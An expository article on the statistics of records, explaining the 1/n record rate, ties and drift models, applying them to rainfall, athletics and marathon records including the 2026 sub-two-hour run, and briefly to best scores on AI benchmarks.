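# Record statistics and AI benchmark records: does the independent-draws model hold when test sets are reused and trained on?

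## What the independent-draws model says about records

Record statistics is the branch of probability theory that studies how often a sequence of results produces a new best and how long each best lasts. Its classical model treats the results as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which is enough to calculate how many records to expect. Researchers have compared this expected number with actual records in rainfall, daily temperatures and athletics. Scores on AI benchmarks also form a sequence in which records can be counted. Suppose that developers have scored 100 AI models on the same benchmark, one after another, and that all the models are equally good, so that only luck separates their scores. On average, about five of the 100 would have set a record when they were scored, counting the first, which had no earlier score to beat.

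A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, such as a set of mathematics problems with a rule for marking the answers. Its test set is the fixed collection of items that every model answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right.

A record is a result better than every earlier result in a sequence, so a record on a benchmark is a new best score. The independent-draws model assumes that all attempts in the sequence are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Attempts are independent if knowing the results of some doesn't help predict the results of the others. They are identically distributed if each has the same chance of scoring in any given range.

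Most of what follows requires only exchangeability, a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution. Results are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in any order, so every arrangement of the same results is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable results need not be independent. For example, if 100 cards numbered 1 to 100 are shuffled and turned over one by one, every order is equally likely, but the draws depend on each other because a card that has appeared cannot appear again.

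### The record rate

If the first n results are exchangeable and no two are equal, the best one is equally likely to be in any of the n positions. The nth attempt is a record exactly when its result is the best of the n, so the probability of a record at attempt n, the record rate, is 1/n.

*Breaking Records and Breaking Boards* (Glick, 1978) explains the proof in terms of ranks. The third of three observations is equally likely to be the smallest, the middle one or the largest, so it is a record with probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, the tenth of ten is a record with probability 1/10. The argument requires only that the observations are exchangeable and have no ties, so the card deck has the same record rate as a sequence of independent draws. A benchmark whose test set happens to be easy, and raises every model's score by the same amount, also has this record rate, because records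 depend only on the order of the scores, which stays the same.

*Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) also gives a longer derivation by calculus. Let f be the density of a single draw and F(x) the probability that a draw falls below x. The nth draw is a record with value x if it lands at x and the n − 1 earlier draws all fall below x, which has density f(x)F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. Integrating over x and substituting u = F(x) gives the integral of uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/n whatever the shape of the distribution. This derivation uses independence to multiply the n − 1 probabilities together, so the argument from positions, which doesn't need independence, is more general.

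Stepanov (2021), in *On the Mathematical Theory of Records*, names a 1952 paper by K. N. Chandler as the first on the mathematics of records. Within two years, statisticians were using counts of records to test data for trends. The standard books are now by Arnold, Balakrishnan and Nagaraja (1998) and by Nevzorov (2001).

### How many records to expect

The expected number of records in n attempts is the sum of the record rates:

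1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

The sum on the left is the nth harmonic number, and 0.577 is Euler's constant. The sum grows very slowly but without limit, so under the model every record is eventually broken.

The spread around this average depends on whether records cluster, and under this model they do not. The nth result is equally likely to take any of the n places in the ranking of the first n results, whatever order the earlier ones arrived in. The chance that it sets a record is therefore exactly 1/n, whether it follows a run of recent records or a long gap without one. In *Théorie des éléments saillants d'une suite d'observations*, Rényi (1962) proved that record events are independent of one another in this way.

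Because the events are independent, their variances add. An event of probability 1/i contributes 1/i − 1/i², and the sum over n attempts is close to ln n + 0.577 − 1.645, or ln n − 1.07. Glick tabulates both quantities:

| Attempts | Expected records | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 1.17 |
| 50 | 4.50 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 2.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.39 | 3.57 |

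Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only 2.3 records on average. Glick found that most people overestimate the number of records, and that even mathematicians and statisticians do so for long sequences.

The exact distribution of the number of records is also known. *A record-driven growth process* (Godrèche and Luck, 2008) uses the fact that every order of n results is equally likely to show that the number of records has the same distribution as the number of cycles in a random permutation of n objects. For 100 attempts, the probability of a single record is 1/100, since the first attempt would have to be the best of all, and the probability of ten or more is below 5%. Any count from two to eight is unremarkable, so the count alone can reveal only large departures from the model. Eight records in 100 attempts is above average but doesn't rule out luck, while 20 would be much harder to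 attribute to luck.

Glick tested the prediction on 65 years of Vancouver precipitation data, split into twelve series, one for each calendar month. The expected number of records in 65 draws is 4.76, and the record highs averaged 4.17 per series. When Glick added the record lows and counted both again with each series read backwards from the latest year, the average over all 48 counts was 4.77. That match slightly overstates the support for the model, because the 48 counts all come from the same twelve series. The highs alone are a fairer test. With twelve series, their average has a standard error of about 0.5, so 4.17 is consistent with the expected 4.76.

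### Waiting for the next record

Suppose the current record was set at attempt j. It still stands after attempt k if the best of the first k results is among the first j, which has probability j/k. A record therefore has an even chance of lasting until the number of attempts doubles. For example, a record set at attempt 40 has an even chance of surviving through attempt 80, a one-in-four chance through attempt 160, and a one-in-ten chance through attempt 400.

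Godrèche and Luck turn this into a recipe for generating record times. The attempt number of the next record is that of the last record divided by a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with the fraction dropped and one added. Apart from the rounding, the natural logarithm of the attempt number therefore rises at each record by the negative logarithm of the random number, which averages exactly 1. Adding 1 to a natural logarithm multiplies the number by e, about 2.718, so the attempt number is usually said to grow by a factor of about e from one record to the next. As the number of records r increases, the rth root of the attempt number of the rth record tends to e with probability one. Glick points out that someone with enough patience could estimate e from the dates of record rainfalls.

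The factor e is an average on the logarithmic scale. The median factor is 2, as the even odds above imply, and the ordinary average is infinite. The second record comes after attempt n only if the first result is the best of the first n, which has probability 1/n. Adding up these probabilities over all n gives the expected attempt number of the second record, and this harmonic sum grows without limit. Glick credits Chandler with the stronger result that the wait between any two successive records also has an infinite mean. The median wait is 4 attempts after the second record, 10 after the third, and then 26, 69 and 183, with each median soon about 2.7 times the one before. Medians or logarithms are therefore better for comparing real waiting times with the model, since a plain average depends mostly on the longest wait in the sample.

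Two further consequences are easy to check on any leaderboard. After 100 attempts, the current record holder is equally likely to be any of the 100, so it has an even chance of being among the first 50. When the number of attempts doubles, whether from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000, there is no new record half the time, and the average number of new records is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2).

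### What depends on the distribution

The results so far, on how many records occur and when, hold for any continuous distribution because they depend only on how the draws rank, not on their size. The margin by which a record is broken does depend on the distribution. If the standing record is x, the next record has the distribution of a single draw conditioned on exceeding x, so the margin depends entirely on the upper tail.

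For draws spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next record lies on average halfway between the current one and the ceiling, so the average margin halves with each record. For draws with an exponential distribution, the average margin stays constant. If the tail follows a power law, margins grow in proportion to the record. The record rate is 1/n in all three cases, but a large jump that is routine under one distribution may be very unlikely under another. Benchmark scores that measure the share of correct answers have a ceiling at 100%, so their margins have to shrink eventually.

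Majumdar, Sabhapandit and Schehr (2026), in *Emergence of Correlations Between Records and Maximum in Random Time Series*, prove that under independent draws from a continuous distribution, the number of records and the value of the maximum are statistically independent for every n. A very high best score is therefore no evidence that many records led up to it. In the shuffled deck, the highest card depends on which cards are in the deck, while the number of records depends on their order.

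Majumdar and colleagues show, however, that this result fails when a single value has a positive probability, as zero does in daily rainfall. In their model, the maximum and the number of records are correlated because both tend to be higher when more days are wet. They found the correlation their formula gives in data from German weather stations. Zero would also have a positive probability on a benchmark so hard that many models score exactly zero.

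### The assumptions

Four assumptions stand behind the 1/n rule and its consequences.

- All attempts come from one fixed distribution. The usual violation is drift, a change over time in the distribution from which attempts come, such as steadily improving athletes or models; later attempts then beat earlier ones more often than 1/n allows. Even weather is not a safe case. Glick notes that Vancouver's observers moved their station several times, and that over centuries the climate itself may shift.
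- Attempts are independent of one another. For counts and timing exchangeability will do, so luck that all attempts share is harmless. Influence that runs forward in time is harmful, for example when a developer studies the scores of earlier models and builds the next one accordingly.
- The number of attempts is known. The n in 1/n has to include the failures and the attempts that nobody published. Suppose that 99 developers each submit one attempt and the hundredth privately runs ten versions and submits the best. The chance that the hundredth entry is a record is then 10/109, or about 9%, where an observer who sees only the list would calculate 1%.
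- There are no ties.

If there are more records than the model predicts, at least one of these assumptions has failed or something unlikely has happened. Determining which takes evidence beyond the count, because improvement and hidden attempts can both produce a surplus. Ties are the exception, because their effect always goes in a known direction and can be calculated in advance.

### Ties and whole-item scores

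A benchmark score is usually the number of correct answers out of a fixed number of items, so only certain scores are possible and two models can easily get the same one. Statisticians call a result a strong or strict record if it beats all earlier results, and a weak record if it equals or beats the best of them. Here, "record" means a strict record.

If a test has ten items and every model has an even chance of answering each one correctly, two models get the same score about 18% of the time. Each model scores higher in half of the remaining 82% of cases, so the second model sets a strict record with probability 0.41, compared with 0.50 under the rule for continuous scores. The probability is 0.25 rather than 0.33 for the third model, and 0.061 rather than 0.100 for the tenth. The expected number of strict records over ten attempts is 2.4, compared with 2.9 without ties.

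If the first n results have a sole best, the same symmetry as before makes it equally likely to be in any position. The strict record rate is therefore 1/n multiplied by the probability that the first n results have no tie for first place. That probability depends on the distribution of scores, so, as Stepanov observes, the timing of records no longer follows the same law for every distribution once scores are discrete.

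The effect of rounding depends on the size of one item compared with the spread of the scores. In *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics*, Wergen, Volovik and colleagues (2012) calculated this effect for several families of distributions, including an approximation for the normal distribution that works well for test scores. Suppose that every model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly. With 100 items, luck gives the scores a standard deviation of four items, and the strict record rate at the hundredth attempt is about 0.7%, compared with 1% in the continuous model. With 1,000 items, the standard deviation is nearly 13 items, and rounding removes only about 9% of the continuous model's rate. If the models also differ in ability, the scores spread out further and ties become rarer.

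Wergen and colleagues also checked their approximation on 50 years of daily temperatures from 361 American weather stations, which reported in whole degrees Fahrenheit. With ties allowed, 75% of the upper records and 78% of the lower records were strict, compared with 79% from the formula. They point out that ties have about as large an effect in these data as the warming trend, so a researcher who ignored rounding could miss a real change or misjudge its size.

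Finer measurements can sometimes break ties caused by rounding. Glick broke several in Vancouver's rounded sunshine figures by going back to the daily weather summaries. When no finer measurement is available, *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) treats a rounded reading that shares the top value with r − 1 earlier ones as a true record with probability 1/r, since each of the r readings is equally likely to have been the highest before rounding. Between 4.2% and 13.5% of the records at the Spanish stations were ties of this sort. This method fits benchmarks less well than temperatures, because rounding can hide a difference between two temperatures, whereas two models that each answer 83 items out of 100 correctly have exactly the same score.

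A ceiling makes the problem worse with time. Wergen considers results that take one of N equally likely values. The rate of strict records then falls towards zero exponentially, much faster than 1/n, because the top value soon appears and nothing can beat it. The rate with ties allowed settles at 1/N, because every new attempt has the same chance of equalling the maximum. On a nearly solved benchmark, strict records must therefore stop at the first perfect score, but anyone who counts ties will keep finding "records" indefinitely.

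A tie for first place can only reduce the number of strict records, so whole-item scoring puts their expected number below the harmonic sum. If a benchmark has produced many more strict records than ln n + 0.577, whole-item scoring cannot be the reason.

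## Track and field: separating chance records from real improvement

Track and field usually produces more records than the independent-draws model predicts. According to Glick, the statisticians F. G. Foster and A. Stuart told the Royal Statistical Society in the 1950s that record performances in the British Amateur Athletic Association's annual competitions were much more common than record high or low annual rainfalls at Oxford. Glick was not surprised, because recruitment and training had intensified for a century. But the extra records do not show which events improved or by how much, and some records would have been set by chance even without improvement.

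### Predicting the best mark of a later period

Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2007), in *Evolution of Athletic Records*, estimated how good the best mark of a period should be if athletes had not improved at all. They treated the best result of each year as one independent draw from a fixed distribution, so the number of draws, N, is the number of years. With f and F defined as for the record rate, the expected best of N years is

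E(max) = N ∫ x F(x)ᴺ⁻¹ f(x) dx

This is the integral for the record rate with each result weighted by its size x, multiplied by N because any of the years could be the best one. Unlike the record rate, this quantity depends on the shape of the distribution. Gembris and colleagues assumed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and fitted an approximation that is accurate to within 0.06% for up to 100 years:

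E(max) ≈ μ + σ [0.818 + 0.574 ln ln N + 0.349 (ln ln N)²]

The bracketed term is 1.54 for ten years, 1.63 for twelve and 2.51 for a hundred. So even if athletes never improve, the best mark of a century should be about one standard deviation above the best mark of a typical decade.

In the men's 100 metres, the world's best performances of each year from 1980 to 1989 had an average speed of 10.037 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.035. If the yearly bests from 1990 to 1999 were ten more draws from the same normal distribution, the fastest would be expected to reach 10.037 + 1.54 × 0.035 = 10.091 metres per second, or a time of 9.91 seconds. The best of ten normal draws has a standard deviation 0.59 times that of a single draw, so the prediction has a standard error of about 0.021. The actual best was 10.215 metres per second, or 9.79 seconds, which is about six standard errors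 faster than predicted and too fast to be plausibly explained by luck under the 1980s distribution.

### The German championships

Gembris and colleagues first applied the method to 22 men's events at the German championships, using results from 1973–1984 to predict the best mark of 1985–1996. The data suited the model because the researchers had left out earlier years and all women's events, where results were still improving, and the javelin, whose rules changed in 1985.

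In 18 of the 22 events, the best mark fell within two standard errors of the prediction. The other four, the discus, the 110-metre hurdles and the 20 km and 50 km walks, all beat it by more than that. The paper's table shows that five more events beat the prediction by between one and two standard errors. Under the model, three or four events should have beaten the prediction by more than one standard error, and about as many should have fallen short by that much. Nine beat it by that much and none fell short by that much, so improvement was probably more widespread than the four clear cases suggest.

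A successful prediction is only weak evidence that performance in an event did not change, because a single best mark varies so much that it can hide a clear change in the average. In the triple jump, the average winning jump rose from 16.37 metres in the first period to 16.92 in the second, a difference that chance would produce about three times in 10,000. Yet the best jump of the second period, 17.31 metres, was only 1.3 standard errors beyond the predicted 17.02.

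In the clear cases, at least part of the gain came from a change in who was competing rather than from the same group of athletes getting better. After German reunification in 1990, former East German athletes dominated both walking events, and Lars Riedel, who dominated the discus, also came from the East.

### The world's best marks

Gembris and colleagues used worldwide results from the 1980s to predict the best results of the 1990s in 19 men's events. They mark the results in 11 events as more than two standard errors from the prediction. The table below gives speeds in metres per second and field marks in metres. Its last column gives the gap between the actual and predicted best, in standard errors of 0.59σ.

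| Event | Average annual best, 1980s | Predicted best, 1990s | Actual best, 1990s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 6.086 | 6.132 | 6.318 | +10.6 |
| 1500 m | 7.113 | 7.156 | 7.281 | +7.6 |
| 100 m | 10.037 | 10.091 | 10.215 | +6.0 |
| 5 km | 6.368 | 6.439 | 6.584 | +5.4 |
| 3000 m steeplechase | 6.125 | 6.191 | 6.306 | +4.7 |
| 200 m | 10.017 | 10.144 | 10.352 | +4.3 |
| Marathon | 5.492 | 5.538 | 5.595 | +3.2 |
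| Triple jump | 17.663 | 17.963 | 18.29 | +2.9 |
| 400 m | 9.028 | 9.156 | 9.264 | +2.2 |
| Hammer | 83.91 | 86.836 | 84.62 | −2.0 |
| Discus | 71.09 | 73.009 | 71.50 | −2.1 |

Nine events beat the prediction, and the hammer and discus fell short of it. The hammer is almost exactly on the limit, which may be why Gembris and colleagues elsewhere count ten events outside it. The discus may be an exception to their statement that no event showed a systematic decline. Its best throw of the 1990s was barely longer than the average annual best of the 1980s, and their comparison of the two decades' medians gives a p-value of 0.02. The p-value for the hammer is 0.66, so there is little sign of a decline.

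These standard errors are somewhat too small because they treat μ and σ as known, when both are estimated from ten results. Roughly correcting for this widens the intervals by about 30% and brings the discus, the hammer and the 400 metres back inside them. The eight events still outside all beat the prediction. Most of the largest gaps are in middle- and long-distance running, where new doping methods may have contributed. The assumption of one fixed distribution fails for at least these eight events.

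### Letting the distribution drift

One way to repair the model is to let the distribution move. Ballerini and Resnick proposed this for improving athletes in 1985, and Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, studied it further. In this linear-drift model, the nth result is

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

where the Y values are independent draws from one distribution and c is the improvement from one attempt to the next. The record rate becomes

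pₙ(c) = ∫ f(x) F(x + c) F(x + 2c) … F(x + (n − 1)c) dx

Here x is the luck of the current attempt. An attempt i steps earlier benefited from ic less improvement, so it would have needed luck above x + ic to prevent a record now. Each factor in the product is the probability that an earlier attempt's luck did not exceed that threshold.

Without drift, every factor equals F(x) and the rate is again 1/n. With drift, the factors for old attempts are very close to 1, because those attempts have almost no chance of still holding the record. In practice, a new attempt only has to beat recent ones. The number of these stops growing, so the record rate settles at a constant above zero. Ballerini and Resnick proved this for any distribution with a finite mean. If the tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, an old result can be large enough to remain the record however fast the drift, and the record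 rate still falls to zero.

An exact formula exists for the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right that often approximates the best of many draws:

pₙ(c) = (1 − e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻ⁿᶜ)

With the distribution in its standard form and c = 0.1, the improvement per attempt is about 8% of a standard deviation. The record rate at the tenth attempt is then 15%, compared with 10% under the independent-draws model. At the hundredth attempt it is 9.5% instead of 1%, and the rate with drift hardly changes after that. The expected number of records in 100 attempts rises from 5.2 to 12.3, so a drift too small to notice from one attempt to the next can more than double the number of records.

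For normally distributed results there is no such exact formula, but Wergen gives an approximation for small drift:

Pₙ(c) ≈ 1/(n + 1) + (c/σ) (2√π/e²) √ln(n²/8π)

The first term is the usual 1/n rule, written differently because Wergen numbers the attempts from zero. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012) number them from one in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, and report good agreement with simulations for n above 7. The second term depends on the drift measured in standard deviations, so the same improvement produces more extra records in an event with consistent results than in one with erratic results.

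If results improve by 1% of a standard deviation a year, the formula gives a record rate 27% higher after 30 years than with no improvement, and just over 50% higher after 50. Daily temperatures at 202 European weather stations drifted by about 1.5% of a standard deviation a year between 1975 and 2005. For that drift, the formula gives an increase of about 41% in heat records, and the observed increase was around 40%. The formula is an approximation that holds only while the total drift, nc, is small compared with σ. Its second term keeps growing slowly with n, so it can't give the constant rate at which records eventually occur.

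### Letting the number of athletes grow

More records can also come from more competitors, even if the distribution of ability never changes. In a model that Yang published in 1975, Nₖ athletes compete at time k, and each produces one independent draw from the same distribution. Everyone who has competed so far is equally likely to be the best of all, so the probability that the newest group contains a new record holder is its share of the total:

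Pₙ = Nₙ / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

If the number of athletes stays the same, this is 1/n. Suppose instead that the number grows by a factor a each time. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the resulting rate:

Pₙ = aⁿ(a − 1) / [a(aⁿ − 1)]

This tends to (a − 1)/a as n increases. For example, if the number of athletes doubles every time, the newest group makes up at least half of everyone who has ever competed, so the chance of a record approaches one half. The result holds for any continuous distribution. Records remain independent, but the average wait for the next one is finite, whereas it is infinite under the independent-draws model.

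Yang estimated that the population behind the Olympic Games grew by about 8% between Games. The long-run record rate would then be 0.08/1.08, or 7.4%, which is one record per event every 13 or 14 Games. Olympic records were broken much more often, so Yang concluded that population growth could not be the main reason. Ballerini and Resnick developed their drift model in response. But Yang's estimate does not rule out a larger effect from the number of competitors, since participation in a sport can grow much faster than the population.

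### Whether one record makes another more likely

Under the independent-draws model, a record at one attempt does not change the chance of a record at the next. With drift it generally does, even though the results themselves are still independent. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables*, measured this effect by dividing the probability of records at two successive attempts by the product of the two record rates. The ratio is 1 if the records are independent, above 1 if a record is more likely right after another record, and below 1 if it is less likely.

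When results drift upward, one record makes another less likely if the results have a normal or uniform distribution, and more likely if the distribution has a heavy enough tail. With the Gumbel distribution, records stay exactly independent. The effect can be small. For draws spread evenly between −1 and 1 with a drift of 0.001 per attempt, the small-drift expansion of Wergen and colleagues puts the chance of records at both the 15th and 16th attempts about 5% lower than if the two were independent. The dependence fades as the two attempts move further apart. Wergen wrote in a later review that the reason for these correlations was still unclear, particularly why one record can make another more likely.

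Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *On the Records* that two explanations for a surplus of records could be separated by whether records attract or repel, meaning whether one record makes another more or less likely. They state that records attract under linear drift and repel when the distribution widens, and they count a growing population as widening. The results of Wergen and colleagues contradict the claim about drift, since records also repel when normally distributed results drift. In Yang's model, a growing population leaves records independent. Attraction or repulsion therefore cannot identify the cause unless the shape of the distribution is already known.

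Athletics records seem to come in clusters. *Record Breaking and Temporal Clustering* (Toxvaerd, 2005) examined the mile, the marathon, the long jump and the one-hour cycling record. Athletes broke the mile record six times between 1942 and 1945, then not again until Roger Bannister ran under four minutes in 1954. John Landy beat Bannister's time about seven weeks later. To test for clustering, Toxvaerd slid a fixed-length window along each timeline and compared the largest number of record dates inside it with what chance would produce if every date were equally likely. The test rejected that assumption at about the 4% level or below in all four disciplines.

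Toxvaerd chose the window lengths after inspecting the plots, which makes small p-values easier to obtain. The independent-draws model also predicts many records near the start of a sequence, so some early clusters need no further explanation. But if the clusters are real, they are evidence against the simplest form of both repairs, because independent records at a constant rate would not cluster this way.

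One possible cause is that athletes learn from each other. Toxvaerd proposes that they believe the standing record is the limit of what is possible and try harder once someone breaks it. A simpler cause is that an outstanding athlete competes many times. In the women's pole vault, Berdahl and colleagues found that four athletes set 48 of 55 records. One athlete's successive attempts are not draws from a large population of athletes, and the good ones are likely to come close together.

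### Better athletes or more athletes

For Gumbel-distributed results, a steady improvement of c per year produces exactly the same record rate at every attempt as growth in the number of athletes by a factor a = eᶜ per year. The best of N standard Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus ln N, so if the number of athletes grows by a factor a each year, the best result drifts upwards by ln a each year. Annual growth of 8% has the same effect as an annual improvement of 0.077, or about 6% of a standard deviation, among a fixed number of athletes. Even a complete list of annual winning marks could not distinguish the two cases, so a list of record dates cannot either.

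Other distributions can leave some difference between the two, but using it requires knowing the distribution. Berdahl and colleagues studied 171 record histories from sports, games, technology and biology. In about two-thirds of them, they could not reject an exponential distribution of waiting times, which Yang's model predicts for exponential population growth. But a steady drift can produce the same pattern. Their fitted growth rates were at most 0.8%, which they took as a sign that other processes were involved.

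The most direct additional evidence is the number of competitors, which a researcher can use to calculate how many records Yang's formula predicts and check whether more were set. The count should include only people who could plausibly win. They are hard to identify in an event such as a city marathon, where most entrants are not trying to win.

Results below first place also help. Berdahl and colleagues collected the top 100 men's and women's times from five major marathons. In New York, the course record fell by 15% in its first five years and by only another 5% in the next 40. During those 40 years, the spread of the top 100 times narrowed in the early 1980s and then widened again, which can't be seen from the record alone. However, a larger field can look like improvement in a top-100 list. If the tail of the distribution is exponential, doubling the number of runners shifts all of the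 top 100 times by about the same amount, just as a general improvement would. The median of a comparable field is more informative because it shifts when runners improve but not when more runners of the same quality enter.

Researchers can also use names to follow the same athletes from year to year. About 14% of the top 100 runners in the marathon data had also finished in the top 100 the year before. If returning athletes improve more than expected for their age and experience, new entrants alone cannot explain the gain. Repeated names also show where the assumption of independence fails. Gembris and colleagues checked the annual winners for such repeats and found that the same athlete seldom led two years in a row, with Riedel and the walker Robert Ihly as exceptions.

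Researchers can also compare events or countries. *Determining the best track performances of all time* combines results from all Olympic running distances in one model. The model includes a trend over time and a separate component for changes in the athlete population's ability. It ranks Lee Evans's 1968 world record in the 400 metres as the best male performance, although later runners have been faster.

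German reunification raised the country's population from about 60 million to about 80 million. Gembris and colleagues expected this to have little effect on most winning marks, because the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of draws, and they found little effect outside the walking events. For comparison, they examined the British championships over the same years. Britain's population had been similar to West Germany's but did not increase so sharply. British results were mostly stable too, apart from a long improvement in the triple jump and a decline in the 5,000 and 10,000 metres.

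## The marathon: a missed forecast and a disputed record

The linear-drift model assumes that athletes improve at the same rate forever. Simon Angus, an economist and data scientist at Monash University in Melbourne, assumed instead that marathon runners improve more slowly as they approach a limit, and used this to forecast when a man would first run an official marathon in under two hours. His best-known forecast was May 2032. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya broke two hours in London on 26 April 2026, and two other men in the race also beat the old world record. In the women's marathon, two statisticians used a different model with drift to judge whether a startling world record was believable, nine months before the record holder received a doping ban.

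### A curve fitted to world records

In *A statistical timetable for the sub-2-hour marathon* (2019), Angus fitted a "limiting exponential" curve to the sequence of world records. In its usual form, the curve is

T(t) = L + A e⁻ᵏᵗ

where T(t) is the record time at date t, L is the limit, A is the gap between the record and the limit at the start, and k sets how fast the gap closes. Each decade closes the same share of whatever gap remains, so the gains shrink.

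The justification comes from the economics of innovation. Training, nutrition, shoes and psychology can each yield a small gain at any time. Angus wrote in Monash Lens' *Marathon under two hours is closer than ever* (2023) that the overall result should be reasonably predictable if such gains arrive at a roughly constant rate. The model therefore does not account for a burst of innovation, such as a new kind of shoe that makes most of the field faster within a few years.

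Records scatter around the curve, so any forecast date depends on the probability chosen for it. Angus (2019), in *How long before someone breaks the two-hour barrier in the men's marathon?*, explained this with the cricketer Don Bradman, who averaged 99.94 runs. If Bradman had batted ten more times, his average over those innings would have had a 95% chance of falling between 71 and 129, while the 95% range for a single innings is 0 to 343. A world record is a single performance, so Angus used the wider kind of range, called a prediction interval.

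Outside's *How Likely Is a Sub-Two Hour Marathon in 2020?* lists the model's odds of a two-hour marathon as 1 in 34 in 2020, 1 in 12 in 2030, 1 in 10 in May 2032 and 1 in 6 in 2040. The chance that it would ever happen was about 1 in 2, which implies that the central curve levelled off at about two hours. May 2032 was the date at which the odds reached 1 in 10, a benchmark Angus had chosen, and not the model's most likely date. But Monash University's publicity piece, *Stopwatch set for milestone marathon in 2032*, announced that a runner would "likely" break two hours in that month.

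It is also unclear what the odds refer to. In 2019 Angus wrote that the chance of someone running under two hours would rise to 10% by May 2032, which sounds like the chance that it would have happened by then. In 2026 he described it as a one-in-ten chance on any given marathon day, which implies a much higher chance over several years. Suppose two races a year are fast enough for a record, and each has a 4% chance of a time under two hours, roughly the average of the model's odds for 2019 to 2026. If the races are independent, the chance of at least one time under two hours in the 14 races by early 2026 is about 43%.

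Neither reading quite fits the data behind the odds, because Angus fitted the curve to world records alone. The scatter around the curve measures only how far those records have fallen from the trend. The odds therefore describe how fast a record would be if someone set one on a given date, not how likely a race is to produce one. The deviations from the curve are also not independent, because each record has to be faster than the one before. After one exceptional time, every later record also lies below the curve until the curve falls to that time.

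### From May 2032 to April 2026

In October 2023 Kelvin Kiptum ran 2:00:35 in Chicago, 34 seconds faster than Eliud Kipchoge's record from the previous year. Angus's original curve put the odds of a time that fast at about 1 in 10. He then refitted the curve with both new records included and announced a new date of March 2027.

This looked like a revision of five years, but the two dates have different odds. May 2032 was the one-in-ten date, while March 2027 was the one-in-four date, which Angus chose because Kiptum's run lay close to that line on the new curve. Carveth, in *Can We Calculate The Limits Of Human Performance?*, gives both dates before and after the update:

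| Odds of a time under two hours | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | May 2032 | November 2018 |
| 1 in 4 | March 2054 | March 2027 |

In a like-for-like comparison, two new records had moved one date by more than 13 years and the other by 27. The new one-in-ten date was already five years in the past. A forecast this sensitive to two data points is much more uncertain than its odds suggest, because the odds are calculated as if the shape of the curve were correct.

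Other methods did no better. Downey (2023), in *Another step toward a two-hour marathon*, noted that the record speed had risen in a straight line since 1970 and extended that line to predict a two-hour marathon in about 2032 or 2033, give or take five or six years. Sawe's run came at the edge of that range or just outside it.

Sawe ran 1:59:30 in London, 65 seconds faster than Kiptum's record. In Monash Lens' *Kenya’s Sawe breaks the two‑hour barrier*, Angus calculated that under the model, with data up to Kiptum's run, a time just under two hours that day had a 1 in 4.29 (23%) chance, and a time as fast as Sawe's had a 1 in 7.4 (14%) chance. The ratio of the two implies that a man who broke two hours that day had a 58% chance of doing so by at least 30 seconds. Most of the surprise was therefore in breaking two hours at all, and at 23% even that was not very surprising. However, Angus told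 Associated Press' *Lowering the marathon mark* that he had thought someone would break the record but "there's no way they'll do sub-2".

### A limit that keeps moving

One race can't refute odds of 1 in 4, or even 1 in 20. The successive estimates of the limit are better evidence about the model, because they should converge if the curve has the right shape.

| Estimate | World record at the time | Estimated limit | Gap |
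|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2:01:39 | 1:58:05 | 3:34 |
| 2023 | 2:00:35 | 1:55:40 | 4:55 |
| 2026 | 1:59:30 | 1:54:00 | 5:30 |

Over this period, the record fell by 2 minutes 9 seconds and the estimated limit by 4 minutes 5 seconds. The men came closer to the old limit, but the gap between the record and the current estimate grew each time. The two estimates also use different odds, 1 in 10 for the first and 1 in 4 for the second. Longer odds correspond to faster times, so a 1-in-10 limit in 2023 would have been faster still, and the change since 2019 even larger.

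In 2019 Angus's estimate seemed to have independent support. In 1991 the physiologist Michael Joyner had used what was known about the human body to calculate a best possible marathon time of 1:57:58, seven seconds from Angus's estimate. After the next two updates the estimates differed by almost four minutes, so the agreement was probably a coincidence.

The women's version of the model erred in the opposite direction. Its one-in-ten date for a time under 2:10 was January 1996, but no woman ran that fast until October 2024. Angus attributed the shortfall to East African women whose talent nobody had yet discovered. As a further reason, Outside's article noted that the women's data began with a time of 3:37:07 in 1963, when most women were not allowed to run marathons, and that the causes of the rapid progress that followed had little to do with getting from 2:15 to 2:10.

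For the men, the article cited larger prizes, which drew the best runners away from the track at a younger age, and new shoes. In both cases the rate of improvement depended on changes in the sport that a curve fitted to past records could not predict. Any model with drift depends on an assumption about how the drift will continue.

### Three men under the old record

The London result is harder to reconcile with the independent-draws model than the date of the first sub-two-hour marathon. According to World Athletics' *Sawe breaks two-hour barrier with 1:59:30 world record at London Marathon* (2026), Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia finished second in his first marathon, in 1:59:41, and Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda finished third in 2:00:28. Both also beat Kiptum's 2:00:35. Each of the first six men ran the fastest time ever for his finishing position.

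Suppose that there had been 1,000 earlier performances by elite men and that ten elite men started in London. If all 1,010 times are exchangeable, the three fastest are equally likely to belong to any three runners. At least three of the ten beat the old record exactly when the three fastest of all 1,010 times come from London. The fastest does with probability 10/1010, the second fastest then with probability 9/1009, and the third with probability 8/1008:

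(10 × 9 × 8) / (1010 × 1009 × 1008) ≈ 0.0000007

This is about 7 in 10 million. The conclusion doesn't depend on the round figure of 1,000, since with only 100 earlier performances the probability would still be about 1 in 1,800. The race attracted attention because of its result, but allowing for that changes the conclusion little. Even over a hundred such races, the chance that at least one would have three men under the old record is below 1 in 10,000.

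The chance that at least one of the ten sets a record is 10/1010, or about 1%, which is low but not extraordinary. Almost all of the improbability comes from three men doing it together.

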